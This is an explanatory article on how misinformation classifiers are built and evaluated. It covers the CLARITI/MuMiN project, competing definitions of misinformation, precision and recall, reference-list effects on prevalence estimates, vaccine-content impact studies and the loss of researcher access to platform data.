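# Building automated misinformation classifiers: how the definition of misinformation shapes the data, the inputs and the harm done by errors

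## What a misinformation classifier is and where its builders have to choose

A misinformation classifier is a program that assigns a piece of online content, such as a post, an article, an account or a whole website, to a category, usually "misinformation" or "not misinformation". Social media companies use these programs because people post far more every day than human moderators could read. Misinformation here means false or misleading content presented as fact, whatever the poster's intent. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread in order to deceive. Not all researchers define these terms this way, and the builders of a classifier have to choose their definitions before they can collect any data.

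Most misinformation classifiers learn from labeled examples. *Truth over Tricks* (2025), a study of misinformation detectors, gives the standard formal statement. Each example is a pair {t, y}, where t is a text and y is its label, 0 for real and 1 for fake. The classifier is a function f with many adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and its prediction for a text is ŷ = f(t | θ). Training adjusts θ so that the predictions match the labels as often as possible.

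Suppose the training data contain a post, labelled "misinformation", claiming that a city's tap water is full of a banned pesticide. An untrained classifier might score the post 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training shifts the classifier's parameters slightly so that the post would score a little higher, then moves on to the next example, repeating this thousands of times. The builders then pick a threshold, and the program flags any item that scores above it. With a threshold of 0.7, the program flags a new post that scores 0.83 but not one that scores 0.6.

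A program could get every training example right by memorising them, so builders hold some examples back. They usually split the labelled data at random into a training set, a validation set for choosing among versions of the model, and a test set for the score they publish. Because random splitting makes the three sets resemble one another, the test score measures how the classifier does on similar posts and is weak evidence of how it will do on next year's posts about new events. Some builders now skip the training and ask a general-purpose language model whether a post is misinformation, but they still need a definition to include in the prompt and labelled examples to check the answers against.

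### What happens to a flagged post

The consequences of a flag depend on the platform. Meta's *How fact-checking works* describes what happens on Facebook, Instagram and Threads outside the United States. Software looks for likely misinformation using signals such as reports from users and comments that express disbelief. Meta may show a suspect post lower in people's feeds before anyone has checked it. Independent fact-checkers then rate the post False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire or True. Meta sharply reduces the reach of posts rated False or Altered, reduces the reach of Partly False posts by less, and adds a notice to those rated Missing Context. The software also finds identical or nearly identical copies and applies notices to them. It generally leaves alone posts that make a similar claim in other words, because a small change in phrasing can change whether a claim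 is true.

Meta penalizes repeat offenders more heavily. According to its *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, when an account keeps posting material rated False or Altered, Meta ranks all the account's posts lower for 90 days, and pages and websites lose the ability to earn money or advertise. Meta does not delete a post because of a bad rating alone.

Meta ended this system in the United States in 2025, replacing its fact-checkers with Community Notes. Users write the notes, and a note appears only when contributors who normally disagree both find it helpful. Notes do not affect how many people see a post, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. Meta began testing them in 16 more countries in September 2026 while continuing fact-checking there, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). In all countries, Meta still removes some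 misinformation, such as posts likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, and still uses machine learning to enforce its rules.

### Counting right and wrong answers

A classifier that sorts posts into two categories can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Take 1,000 invented posts, of which 100 are misinformation, and a classifier that flags 120:

| | Misinformation | Not misinformation | Total |
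|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 860 (true negatives) | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 40 false positives are legitimate posts that the program labeled as misinformation. SBS's *How do social media platforms fact-check content, and is it working?* (2026) describes a mistake of this kind, in which Meta flagged correct information about an attack on Kyiv as false. The 20 false negatives are misinformation that the program missed.

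Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, (80 + 860) / 1,000, or 94%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never flagged anything would score 90% on the same posts, 900 of which are fine. Precision and recall are harder to inflate this way. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are misinformation, 80 / 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of the misinformation that the program caught, 80 / 100, or 80%.

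The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), which here is 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A classifier with perfect precision that caught only a tenth of the misinformation would have an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55. The score also depends on which category is the target. If the task is to recognise legitimate posts, the same table gives an F1 of 0.97, and averaging the two F1-scores gives a macro-F1 of 0.85.

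All these figures depend on which posts the builder counts as misinformation. Suppose that 20 of the 100 misinformation posts make claims that fact-checkers rated "half true", and that the classifier flagged 15 of them. A builder who thinks half-true claims are legitimate moves those 20 posts into the other column. The classifier still flags the same posts, but the table now has 65 true positives, 55 false positives and 15 false negatives. Precision drops from 67% to 54% and F1 from 0.73 to 0.65, while recall rises slightly to 81%.

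### Five steps and the choices inside them

Builders face decisions like the one about half-true claims throughout development. Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical, political and epistemic implications of machine learning (mis)information classification*, call these decisions contingencies, meaning points where another reasonable choice was available and would have led to different outcomes or harms. They identified contingencies by following a team as it built one classifier in the CLARITI project at the University of Bristol.

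Two of the four authors, Dan Saattrup Nielsen and Ryan McConville, were the data scientists building it. The other two, Andrés Domínguez Hernández and Richard Owen, are social scientists who study how scientific and technical work gets done. The four met regularly for about eight months while the technical work went on. They used collaborative ethnography, in which the people being observed also help to interpret, criticise and write the account. The social scientists began by asking the data scientists what they counted as misinformation and what they counted as true (Domínguez Hernández and Owen, 2024, *'We have opened a can of worms'*). The group drew mind maps and a diagram of the whole process, and the data scientists corrected and expanded the social scientists' drafts.

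The diagram divides the work into five steps: problem definition, choice of inputs and outputs, ground truth, validation and deployment.

Defining the problem means deciding what counts as misinformation and what might reveal it. A builder who thinks that people who invent news write in a livelier style will look for emotional or subjective wording. Another, persuaded by studies in which false stories spread faster than true ones, will count shares and replies. Because one classifier uses wording and the other uses spread, they will fail on different posts. CLARITI started from six hypotheses of this kind, including ones about users, images and hashtags.

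Builders then have to turn those ideas into data. The inputs are whatever the classifier receives, and the outputs are the categories it can return. CLARITI used text, images and records of activity on Twitter, and its two outputs were "factual" and "misinformation". Convenience was an important reason for these choices. Researchers could easily get this material, and results were easier to compare because other groups used the same sources.

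*A toolkit of dilemmas* (Domínguez Hernández and Galanos, 2023) describes a general dilemma in machine learning. A team can start from the problem and look for data, which may be expensive or may not exist, or it can start from the data it has and inherit the categories that came with them. The paper's example is an old database that records only two sexes and is later used to make automated decisions about transgender and non-binary people. For a misinformation classifier, the inherited categories are often fact-checkers' rating scales.

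Builders have to choose their ground truth, the labelled examples they treat as correct. For a dataset called MuMiN, CLARITI took the published verdicts of fact-checking organisations and reduced them to its own categories. "Half true" became "misinformation". CLARITI put inconclusive verdicts such as "not sure" in a third category, "other", and left those claims out of the dataset. It also kept only claims on which the verdicts were unanimous. These decisions are easy to defend, but another team could easily have defended the opposite ones.

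Validation means testing the finished model on the examples held back. About 95% of CLARITI's claims were misinformation, so a program that called everything misinformation would have been about 95% accurate and wrong about every true claim. The team therefore reported F1-scores for each category instead of accuracy. It also split the data by news event rather than at random, as is usual, so that the classifier was tested on events absent from its training. This made the test harder and its results more credible. But as Domínguez Hernández and colleagues point out, even 100% accuracy on such a test means only that the model has reproduced every label the fact-checkers gave.

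In deployment, the last of the five steps, a platform attaches an action to the classifier's output: a ban, a lower ranking, a warning notice, or a place in the queue for a human moderator. At companies such as Meta, the deployed software also picks out posts for fact-checkers to examine, and their verdicts help to train the next version.

### Why the study rejects the idea of a neutral classifier

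Domínguez Hernández and colleagues conclude that there is "no such thing as an impartial or neutral (mis)information classifier", because every step in building one requires a choice, and usually more than one option is reasonable. The finished classifier therefore reflects the judgements, and sometimes the interests, of whoever made those choices, including the fact-checkers and platforms that supplied the material.

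The study defends expertise, journalism and fact-checking as useful, if partial, and does not claim that truth is a matter of opinion. Its argument also doesn't make all classifiers equally good, since a program that marks a well-documented event as fake is wrong under any sensible definition. The argument is strongest for borderline cases such as half-true claims, where two competent teams can disagree without either making an error. It still has some force when every fact-checker agrees that a claim is false, because someone chose to check that claim and not others.

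This complaint differs from the familiar one that the data are biased. Removing bias makes sense when there is an agreed right answer and the data lean away from it. The researchers do not regard bias as bad in itself. Trusting scientists over anonymous accounts is a bias, but they think it is socially acceptable and may well help. They want builders to state such preferences openly rather than try to remove them.

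Domínguez Hernández and Owen report that the research team disagreed on this. The data scientists thought that larger and better balanced ground truth could offset the tool's limitations in future, and the social scientists thought that it could not. More data can help a classifier cope with new languages and topics, because one trained on a single language or subject performs poorly on others. But adding more half-true claims would not settle how to classify them. Balancing the data can also backfire. The CLARITI team considered adding articles from trusted news outlets to make up for a shortage of true examples, but decided against it because the model might have learned to tell the new data from the old instead of fact from falsehood.

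The study has limits as evidence, and its authors acknowledge the main ones. It covers a single project and a limited selection of the technical literature, and it reflects the team's own concerns and experiences. Two of its authors were describing their own work. Nobody built a second CLARITI with different choices, so the study can show where the builders had to choose but not how much each choice mattered. Its list of contingencies is most useful as a guide to which choices to examine.

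The early choices are the hardest to see or undo because each later step builds on them. The definition determines the labels, and those labels then serve as the answer key for the test, so a classifier can score well even if the definition is bad. Unless the builders document which claims they left out and which verdicts they merged, outsiders cannot tell from the finished dataset. CLARITI's own first technical publications came out on the project's original schedule, before the joint findings were ready, and did not mention them.

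## Defining misinformation and choosing what to judge

Researchers have proposed many definitions of misinformation, and some contradict each other. Zeng and Brennen (2023) collected several in *Misinformation*. One covers only inaccurate information that people spread by accident. Another covers any claim that distorts common understandings of verifiable facts. A third covers claims that lack near-universal agreement at a particular moment, which would include much of what scientists are still arguing about.

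Much of the difficulty in defining misinformation concerns intent. Some scholars use "misinformation" only for honest mistakes and "disinformation" for deliberate deception. Others treat disinformation as one kind of misinformation. Zeng and Brennen think this second definition suits most empirical research, since investigators can seldom establish why somebody posted something. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues also use this definition.

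*A survey of expert views on misinformation* (Altay and colleagues, 2023) asked 150 academics who study misinformation to choose among six definitions. The largest group, 43%, chose "false and misleading information", and another 30% chose the same phrase with "spread unintentionally" added. Only 16% chose a definition limited to false information. In total, 40% chose a definition that required the spread to be unintentional, including 57% of qualitative researchers and 30% of quantitative ones.

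When the experts judged examples, most counted pseudoscience (85%), conspiracy theories (79%) and lies (75%) as misinformation, and 77% said that satire does not count. Their answers on other examples varied by discipline. Hyperpartisan headlines counted for 64% of psychologists and 23% of political scientists, and clickbait headlines for 65% of computational scientists and 22% of political scientists. A team advised by psychologists would therefore probably label many posts as misinformation that a team advised by political scientists would not. Some of the gap may come from different readings of "hyperpartisan", which the survey did not define. Most respondents also worked in the Global North.

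The public, however, seems to associate misinformation with intent. Yee's *Machine Learning, Misinformation, and Citizen Science* cites a survey of 4,407 people in Russia, Turkey, Britain and the United States, in which up to 69% thought of misinformation as information designed to mislead. If a platform's notice calls a post misinformation, the platform may mean only that the post is wrong, but the person who wrote it may read the notice as an accusation of lying.

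### Seven definitions a builder can use

A builder needs a definition of misinformation based on something a person or program can observe. The table below lists seven such definitions. Its last two columns describe the errors a program would make even if it applied the definition perfectly. Errors are judged against the working definition, which is false or misleading content presented as fact, whatever the intent.

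| Misinformation is... | What the builder must measure | Who supplies the labels | Typical false positives | Typical false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a claim that evidence contradicts | whether the best current evidence conflicts with the claim | fact-checkers, subject experts, reference databases | claims that later evidence supports; jokes read literally | true facts arranged to mislead; claims nobody has checked |
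| content made to deceive | what the author knew and wanted | investigators, platforms, governments | sincere people who resemble or associate with deceivers | honest mistakes |
| content from an unreliable source | the publisher's record | organisations and academics who rate websites | accurate stories on badly rated sites | errors in respected outlets; posts by people nobody has rated |
| content in a deceptive style | emotional, exaggerated or subjective wording | usually fact-checkers or site raters, whose labels the builder matches to wording | satire; angry but accurate posts | falsehoods in sober prose |
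| content that spreads in a typical pattern | speed and shape of sharing, replies | usually fact-checkers, whose verdicts the builder matches to sharing records | true news that goes viral | rumours with few shares; everything in its first hours |
| content likely to cause harm | how many people see it and what it does to them | health or security experts, platform policy staff, experimenters | accurate warnings that put people off something useful | falsehoods with no obvious victim |
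| accurate but misleading content | what readers conclude, and whether evidence supports it | panels of readers together with subject experts | reports that leave out minor context; opinion pieces | outright fabrications, unless the builder adds a rule for them |

Contradiction by evidence is closest to what most people mean by "false", and a platform can explain it to someone whose post it has flagged. Its main weakness is that evidence changes. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues recount that for most of 2020 Western media dismissed the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan as a conspiracy theory. In 2021 calls to investigate grew, and fact-checkers changed their position. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, withdrew its original verdict and described the claim as widely disputed. During the controversy Facebook's software labelled as misinformation a news article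 that criticised the World Health Organization, and the company corrected the label after the outlet complained. Zeng and Brennen advise tying each judgement to a moment in time. A builder can do that by storing the date and evidence for every label, but somebody then has to revisit old labels.

If misinformation is defined by deception, labellers need evidence that is rarely in the post itself. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of Hamilton 68, a dashboard whose operators announced in 2017 that they were tracking more than 600 Twitter accounts linked to Russian influence operations. Hundreds of news stories cited it. Twitter's staff investigated the accounts and concluded that they were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". The people behind them had done little more than post things that resembled Russian messaging.

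Judging the source takes much less work, since one rating covers everything a site publishes. But that rating reflects the site's average quality. *SoK*, a review of research on misinformation detection (Xiao and Mayer, 2023), cites a finding that site ratings are a poor guide to whether single articles are true and hide differences in quality between topics.

A program can measure style and spread without knowing anything about the topic, but neither is necessarily connected with falsehood. Xiao and Mayer cite research showing that satire and misinformation are stylistically similar, and they point out that a detector relying on viral spread cannot catch a rumour before it has spread. The best-known evidence that falsehoods travel faster than truth is also limited in scope. According to the Cato Institute, the study behind it looked at contested stories that fact-checkers had taken up, and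 the researchers saw that true news outside that group often went viral too.

Most people worry about misinformation because of the harm it does, but the harm done by a single post is hard to measure. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, concludes that misinformation has a small average effect on people's intentions. In one experiment it reviews, people who saw five posts containing vaccine misinformation became slightly less likely to say they would "definitely" get vaccinated. In another, false information about COVID-19 slightly reduced people's intention to get vaccinated and changed none of their other intentions. Labeling individual posts as harmful would therefore require either experiments with very large samples or experts' guesses.

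Accurate but misleading content is the hardest to label because readers draw false conclusions from it even though it contains no sentence a fact-checker could mark as wrong. Xiao and Mayer found no paper in their collection aimed at detecting insinuation, suggestion or leading questions.

### Three items under every definition

Suppose a platform has to deal with three items. A satirical website reports that a city council will replace its buses with camels, and people share the story 300,000 times. A respected newspaper correctly reports that a healthy nurse died three days after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline puts the two events side by side, readers learn only in the ninth paragraph that doctors do not know the cause, and the story spreads quickly. Finally, a man mistakenly believes that the local hospital's emergency department has closed for the night and tells his neighbourhood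 group. Four people share his post.

| Definition | Camel satire | Report of the nurse's death | Hospital rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence contradicts it | Flag, if the program reads it literally | Pass: every statement is true | Flag, if anyone checks it |
| Made to deceive | Pass: the author meant to amuse | Pass, without proof of the editor's motive | Pass: he was sincere |
| Unreliable source | Flag, if the list of bad sites includes satire | Pass: the newspaper has a good rating | Pass: nobody has rated him |
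| Deceptive style | Flag: probably, given its exaggeration | Pass: it is in ordinary news prose | Pass: it is one plain sentence |
| Typical spread | Flag: it spread like a popular falsehood | Flag, for the same reason | Pass: four shares |
| Likely harm | Pass: nobody will wait for a camel | Flag: it may put people off vaccination | Flag or pass, depending on how the builder adds up harm |
| Accurate but misleading | Pass, unless many readers believe it | Flag: readers will infer a cause | Pass: it is simply false |

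In the working sense, the newspaper report and the hospital rumour are misinformation and the camel story, which is a joke, is not. Most of the definitions misclassify at least one of the three. The definition based on style does worst, because it flags the camel story and misses the other two.

Judging by harm can classify all three correctly, depending on how the builder measures it. A reader who believed the rumour could die if he had a heart attack that evening and drove to a hospital further away, so a builder who looks at the worst outcome for one reader will flag it. A builder who multiplies the average effect by the number of readers will not, because so few people saw it. Even when judging by harm gives the right answer, it does so without considering whether the claim is true. A builder using it would also flag an accurate report that a manufacturer had recalled a contaminated batch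 of vaccine, if the report made readers nervous about vaccines in general.

Builders can combine definitions. One workable rule is to flag an item if its author presents it as fact and either the evidence contradicts it or most readers draw a conclusion from it that the evidence doesn't support. This rule sorts the three items correctly, but someone has to make several judgements about every training example. Meta's fact-checkers work roughly this way, with separate ratings for satire and missing context.

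The same text can be misinformation in one context and not in another. One of the most widely shared false stories of 2016, in which the Pope endorsed Donald Trump for president, began as satire, and a hyperpartisan website later passed it on. A classifier that receives only the words cannot distinguish the two versions.

### Claim, article, account, network or website

Builders also have to decide what to judge. Xiao and Mayer reviewed papers from 2009 to 2024 and sorted them by the smallest unit each method tried to classify, which gave five types of unit.

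A claim is a statement with at least a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "the hospital has closed its emergency department". About 15% of the papers judged claims. An article is a piece of news writing of at least 100 words (24% of the papers). An account is everything a platform holds about one user, including the profile, posts and account age (about 15%). A network is a set of users and their interactions (20%). A website is a whole news site, including its text, images and host servers. Some papers covered more than one unit; for example, methods for judging social media posts often fell between categories.

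The unit a classifier judges determines how much material an error affects. If an article of 900 words contains one false sentence, a classifier that judges claims can flag that sentence alone, but one that judges articles has to give all 900 words the same label. Xiao and Mayer criticise article-level methods for applying "true" or "false" to texts in which only a sentence or two may be slightly inaccurate. Judging an account means treating a person's accurate posts as suspect because of the others, and judging a website does the same to every journalist who works there. However, larger units give a classifier much more information, and a single sentence may contain no clue to whether it is true.

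Xiao and Mayer then compared the stated target of each method, meaning what its authors said it detected, with its actual target, meaning what it in fact classified. The two were often different:

- Claim-level methods came closest to checking facts. Some compared a statement with a reference text, and others searched a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between things. But about 60% of the papers at this level relied on other signals, such as writing style, the reputation of the source, or what commenters said.
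- Article-level methods all used proxies. Some treated strongly negative wording as a sign of falsehood, and others looked for topics on which the authors already knew that rumours were circulating.
- Account-level methods often went in a circle. The authors trained a program on a list of known trolls, meaning accounts that people run to provoke or manipulate others, and the program then found accounts that behaved like them or talked to them. Such a program recognises more of the same and cannot discover a new kind of manipulation.
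- Network-level methods all looked for patterns in how users interact and how content travels. People who coordinate may be doing so openly, as campaigners do, and people who hide their identity may have no bad purpose.
- Half of the website-level methods swapped the question of a site's credibility for something simpler, such as the wording of its web address or the demographics of its visitors.

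Xiao and Mayer found that very few of the methods that claimed to detect misinformation verified any facts. Their finding covers influential academic work on English text up to 2024. They chose mostly highly cited papers, left most discussion of large language models for later, and could not examine commercial systems in the same depth. Within those limits, their coding looks reliable, since a second coder went through 30 randomly chosen papers and the agreement score was above 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Their replications of three of the methods support the same finding.

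A proxy can be appropriate when a platform is deciding which posts its fact-checkers should read first. Unusual sharing is a reasonable signal for that purpose, and "unusual sharing" is an accurate name for it. The problem arises when the platform labels the same score "misinformation" and uses it to lower the post's ranking. Xiao and Mayer advise researchers to ask at the outset what signal they will actually detect, how closely it matches what they care about, and how easily a dishonest person could avoid it.

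### How much the choice of reference list matters

Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020), in *Higher Ground?*, tested the effect of changing only the definition while keeping the data the same. They collected five published lists of fake news sites and three lists of traditional ones. The fake news lists came from a group of academics and librarians, the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check, PolitiFact, the online newspaper the Daily Dot, and a team of economists who had merged several earlier lists. They ranged from 175 to 1,183 sites.

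Close to half of all the sites appeared on just one of the five lists, and only 5.7% appeared on all five.

Bozarth and colleagues then took about a million tweets from the 2016 US election campaign that mentioned Trump or Clinton and linked to a site on one of the lists. For each pairing of a fake news list with a traditional list, they calculated

prevalence = F / (F + T),

where F is the number of tweets linking to fake news sites and T is the number linking to traditional ones. The answer ran from about 2% to 40%, depending on the pairing. Two researchers could have read the same tweets and reported either that fake news was a marginal nuisance or that it made up two-fifths of the news people were sharing.

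Most of the difference came from sites of mixed factualness, which publish a good deal of accurate news along with unreliable stories. These sites drew an average of 700 to 2,400 tweets each, compared with 150 to 660 for traditional outlets. When Bozarth and colleagues removed the mixed sites, the range shrank to between 1.3% and 20.1%. Such sites are hard to classify for the same reason as half-true claims. The choice of which list of traditional outlets to use made very little difference.

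Some conclusions held whichever lists were used. In all 15 pairings, fake news increased during the general election campaign, and the fake news sites gave more of their coverage than traditional outlets did to Clinton's emails and less to the election itself. But after a scandal involving a candidate, the share of fake news rose with one pairing and fell with another. A researcher who wants to know whether fake news increased during that campaign can therefore choose among the lists fairly freely, but the choice affects estimates of how much fake news there was. Classifier builders need such an estimate because prevalence affects precision.

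### True stories that did more than false ones

The invented report of the nurse's death is modeled on a real case. In early 2021, a doctor in the United States died after a COVID-19 vaccination, and a factual news story about the death circulated on Facebook. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* compares the damage done by that kind of story with the damage done by a fabricated post about microchips in the vaccine.

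Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tried to measure this in a 2024 *Science* paper. They defined a link's impact as roughly the number of people who saw it times the average change in their intention to get vaccinated. With invented numbers, a link that 100,000 people see and that lowers intentions by one percentage point has an impact of 1,000 people. A link that lowers intentions by only a fifth of a point but reaches 10 million people has an impact of 20,000.

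The Network Science Institute's *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (2025) estimated the effect of each of 13,206 links about vaccines by running experiments with 18,725 participants and extending the results with crowdsourced ratings and machine learning. About 233 million Americans were using Facebook. The links drew 2.7 billion views, and posts that fact-checkers had flagged accounted for 0.3% of them, according to MIT Sloan (2024). Links to low-credibility websites accounted for 5.1%.

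The flagged falsehoods were more persuasive to those who saw them, but so many more people saw the unflagged content encouraging doubts about vaccines that its total effect was 46 times as large. Penn Engineering estimates that the unflagged content lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 2.3 percentage points, or about 3 million people. Dividing by 46 gives about 0.05 points for the flagged falsehoods. VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation* reports that the best predictor of how much a story would discourage people was how strongly it implied that vaccines are a health risk.

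A classifier that perfectly reproduced the fact-checkers' flags would have covered 0.3% of the views, and one that relied on websites' reputations would have covered about 5%. Neither would have flagged the newspaper story about the doctor.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the figure of 46. The study measured what people said they intended to do after seeing a post in an experiment, not whether they got vaccinated. It covers one topic on one platform in one country. The ratio also depends on how much the fact-checkers flagged. Facebook reduces the reach of posts that fact-checkers rate false, so some of the flagged posts probably had few viewers because they were flagged. Without flagging, the falsehoods might have had a considerably larger effect.

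It also doesn't follow that a platform should suppress the story about the doctor. The death happened, and investigating it was in the public interest. A more careful headline would have served readers better, and a platform could add a note giving the number of vaccinations and of such deaths. These responses require a different kind of judgement from "false", and a classifier with two outputs can't express it.

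### Can anyone draw the line?

Philosophers have asked whether flagging misinformation can be fair at all. One argument separates disagreement over policy from disagreement over labelling. The policy disagreement is about whether a platform should act against false content, deceitful content, or anything that misleads. Even people who agree on the policy can disagree about whether a particular article fits it.

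A platform can lose its users' trust if its definition of misinformation differs from theirs. If it flags only falsehoods but users think it flags everything misleading, they may assume that a slanted story is reliable because it wasn't flagged. If it flags more than they think it should, they may call it censorship.

Some labelling questions, such as whether an event happened or a politician said certain words, are easy in principle, even if answering them takes time and money. Others are hard because no further evidence would settle them. In 2019 Beto O'Rourke, then a Democratic presidential candidate, said that he would end tax exemptions for religious organisations that oppose same-sex marriage. ABC News reported this in similar terms. The *National Review*, a conservative magazine, said that he proposed to "oppress" the church, and the website LGBTQ Nation said he was ahead of his time.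 The word "oppress" both describes and condemns the policy, so a fact-checker who rules on the headline has to take a view about the proper relation of church and state. Exempting such pieces as opinion doesn't solve the problem. Fact-checkers working with Facebook once flagged an article by two scientists who disputed the reliability of climate models. The label was removed because the article was an opinion piece, although the scientists plainly wanted readers to accept its factual claims.

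Yee also asks who gets to define misinformation. Four groups supply the labels: experts such as journalists and academics, members of the public whom researchers pay for small online tasks, private companies, and governments. Yee's examples show how arbitrary the choice can be. Paid online workers judged the credibility of rumours that spread on Twitter after the 2010 earthquake in Chile. A classifier of fake images on the Chinese platform Weibo used Xinhua, the state news agency, as one of its authorities.

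Yee borrows two criteria from psychology, where researchers also measure things they cannot see, such as intelligence. Construct legitimacy requires the labellers' concept to be defensible. Construct validity requires the classifier to track that concept and produce results that fit the preferences and goals of the people it affects. High accuracy on a test set does not show that a classifier meets either criterion.

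Yee argues against defining misinformation as falsehood because most past scientific theories turned out to be false, and nobody wants to call the history of science misinformation. Photographs can also mislead, though they are neither true nor false. Whether something misleads depends on what people care about and how they read it, so Yee concludes that misinformation is relative to a community's values. On this view, a classifier that flagged criticism of astrology as misinformation would be valid in an isolated community where everyone believes in astrology. Yee accepts this, provided that the results affect nobody outside the community and nobody inside it dissents.

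Defining misinformation as falsehood is easier to defend than this argument allows. A builder can define it as a claim that contradicts the best evidence available at the time. Newton's physics would then not have counted as misinformation in its day, because it was the best available theory. Yee suggests that someone who dreads a rare side effect may call a vaccine "ineffective" without contradicting themselves. That dread may be an understandable reason to refuse the vaccine, but it has no bearing on whether the vaccine prevents severe illness. Values determine which claims are worth checking and how much emphasis is too much, but not whether a factual claim is true.

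Yee's practical proposals don't depend on the relativism. Yee proposes that labellers should represent the people a classifier affects, that those people should consent to it as far as possible, and that it might be right to give extra weight to vulnerable groups such as the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar against whom Facebook posts incited violence. A representative panel seems a better source of labels than a handful of journalists for headlines about oppression, where experts have no special authority, but it would add little for the claim that vaccines contain microchips.

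The Cato Institute objects that misinformation is too elastic a concept to enforce rules against. It lists ten statements about COVID-19 that people could call misleading but could not show to be false. They include a warning from someone who had a bad reaction to the vaccine, and the remark that a man died 48 hours after his dose, with the question "coincidence?" Cato argues that every report leaves something out, so a broad definition could cover nearly any statement, and whoever enforces the rule will tend to notice omissions by people they disagree with. Researchers who do not share Cato's politics also worry about abuse. Zeng and Brennen note that authoritarian governments use the label to prosecute dissidents, and Altay and colleagues warn that vague definitions make it easier for policymakers to silence opponents.

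The usual reply is that blatant falsehoods can be identified without settling the hard cases, just as some men are plainly bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Cato concedes this when it lists statements that anyone can show to be false, such as that the Earth is flat or that vaccines contain microchips. Zeng and Brennen likewise caution that doubts about political facts are no reason to stop distinguishing accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

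The reply is a good one, but Allen, Watts and Rand's results suggest that, at least for vaccines, it addresses only a small part of the problem. Clear falsehoods made up a tiny part of what people saw and accounted for a small part of the measured effect. A builder who flags only those can defend nearly every flag but will miss most of what discouraged people from getting vaccinated. Flagging misleading content as well will catch more of it, along with some true stories that people had good reason to read. The term is also less elastic than Cato suggests, because misleadingness is partly measurable. Researchers can show a headline to several hundred people and ask what they concluded. If most of them say that the vaccine killed the nurse, and her doctors say that they do not know, the headline misled them. Someone still has to choose how many readers count as "most" and what a platform should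 do about a true story that misleads them.

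## Choosing the input variables

A classifier receives words, pictures and numbers, and cannot check a claim directly, for example by calling a hospital to ask whether its emergency department is open. Its builders therefore choose input variables, such as the text of a post or the number of replies, based on guesses about how misinformation looks or behaves differently from everything else.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues list the six hypotheses that the CLARITI team started from. The team then collected variables to match them, which *MuMiN* (Nielsen and McConville, 2022) describes. For each variable, the right-hand column of the table gives a case in which it would mislead a classifier.

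| Hypothesis | Variables in the MuMiN dataset | What would mislead a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| People reply to and retweet misinformation differently | Replies to each post, and a sample of 100 users who retweeted it | Accurate but divisive news, which also draws angry replies |
| Misinformation comes with different images | Pictures in posts, linked articles and user profiles | A genuine photograph with a false caption |
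| Different people discuss it | Whom they follow, who follows them, and their 100 latest posts | People who debunk rumours and therefore talk to those who spread them |
| It spreads faster | Retweets | An accurate earthquake warning |
| It attracts different hashtags | Hashtags in posts and in users' descriptions of themselves | Fact-checkers who use a rumour's hashtag to reach its readers |
| A classifier trained on one language or topic fails on others | No new variable, but claims in 41 languages from 115 fact-checking organisations | About half the claims concern COVID-19, so a model can still lean on pandemic vocabulary |

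Nielsen and McConville collected so much besides text because the wording of a claim is tied to its event. Learning the vocabulary of one election does little to help a model classify claims about an earthquake. They hoped that people's reactions would vary less between events.

Their results gave this hope modest support. They compared a text-only model with a graph model that also received the network of replies, users, hashtags and articles around each post. At labelling posts in the largest version of the dataset, the graph model had a macro-F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.53 for text alone and 0.49 for always choosing the more common label. On the medium-sized version, though, text alone did better, 0.57 against 0.54. The graph model received most of the surrounding variables at once, without profile pictures, article pictures or users' other posts, so we can't tell from these scores which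 of the hypotheses were right.

The team also had to limit how much it collected, so it searched only for posts that contained a link or an image, and then discarded those with fewer than five retweets, about 90% of the total. If a man wrote a text-only post telling his neighbours that the hospital had closed, and four people retweeted it, the post would fail both conditions.

### What platforms let researchers collect

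According to Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, Twitter was convenient for CLARITI because academics could then get 10 million tweets a month for free through a straightforward application, whereas Meta made its data harder to obtain. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review of work on automated accounts, found that most studies in its field also used Twitter. Researchers' descriptions of the signs of misinformation are therefore often based on Twitter users who post publicly and use hashtags.

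Fact-checking is slow, but a program can collect likes, shares and comments by the million, so builders have also used this data in place of fact-checks. One group of researchers measured how puzzled people sounded in their comments and treated this as an early sign of misinformation. Puzzlement is a reasonable proxy (a measurable substitute for what the builder wants to know), since readers often notice when something is off. But people also write "this can't be real" under accurate reports of strange events, and they don't write it under a falsehood that everyone in their group already believes.

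Twitter, now X, ended free academic access in 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). By late 2023 researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of X, The Japan Times (2023) reported. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt et al., 2024, count revised in 2025) found 33,306 studies that used Twitter's data. According to a summary of the paper, the number of such studies grew by about 25% a year until 2022 and fell by 13% in 2024.

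The closure affected MuMiN directly because Twitter's terms allowed Nielsen and McConville to publish only the ID numbers of posts and users. Anyone who wants the posts themselves has to fetch them from X. The posts are also disappearing. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022), a test of Twitter's academic interface, found that the number of tweets still available dropped significantly over time. Twitter removed all public data from accounts that it banned or that their owners closed. This probably removes some of the worst offenders from a misinformation dataset, along with the examples that account variables depend on most.

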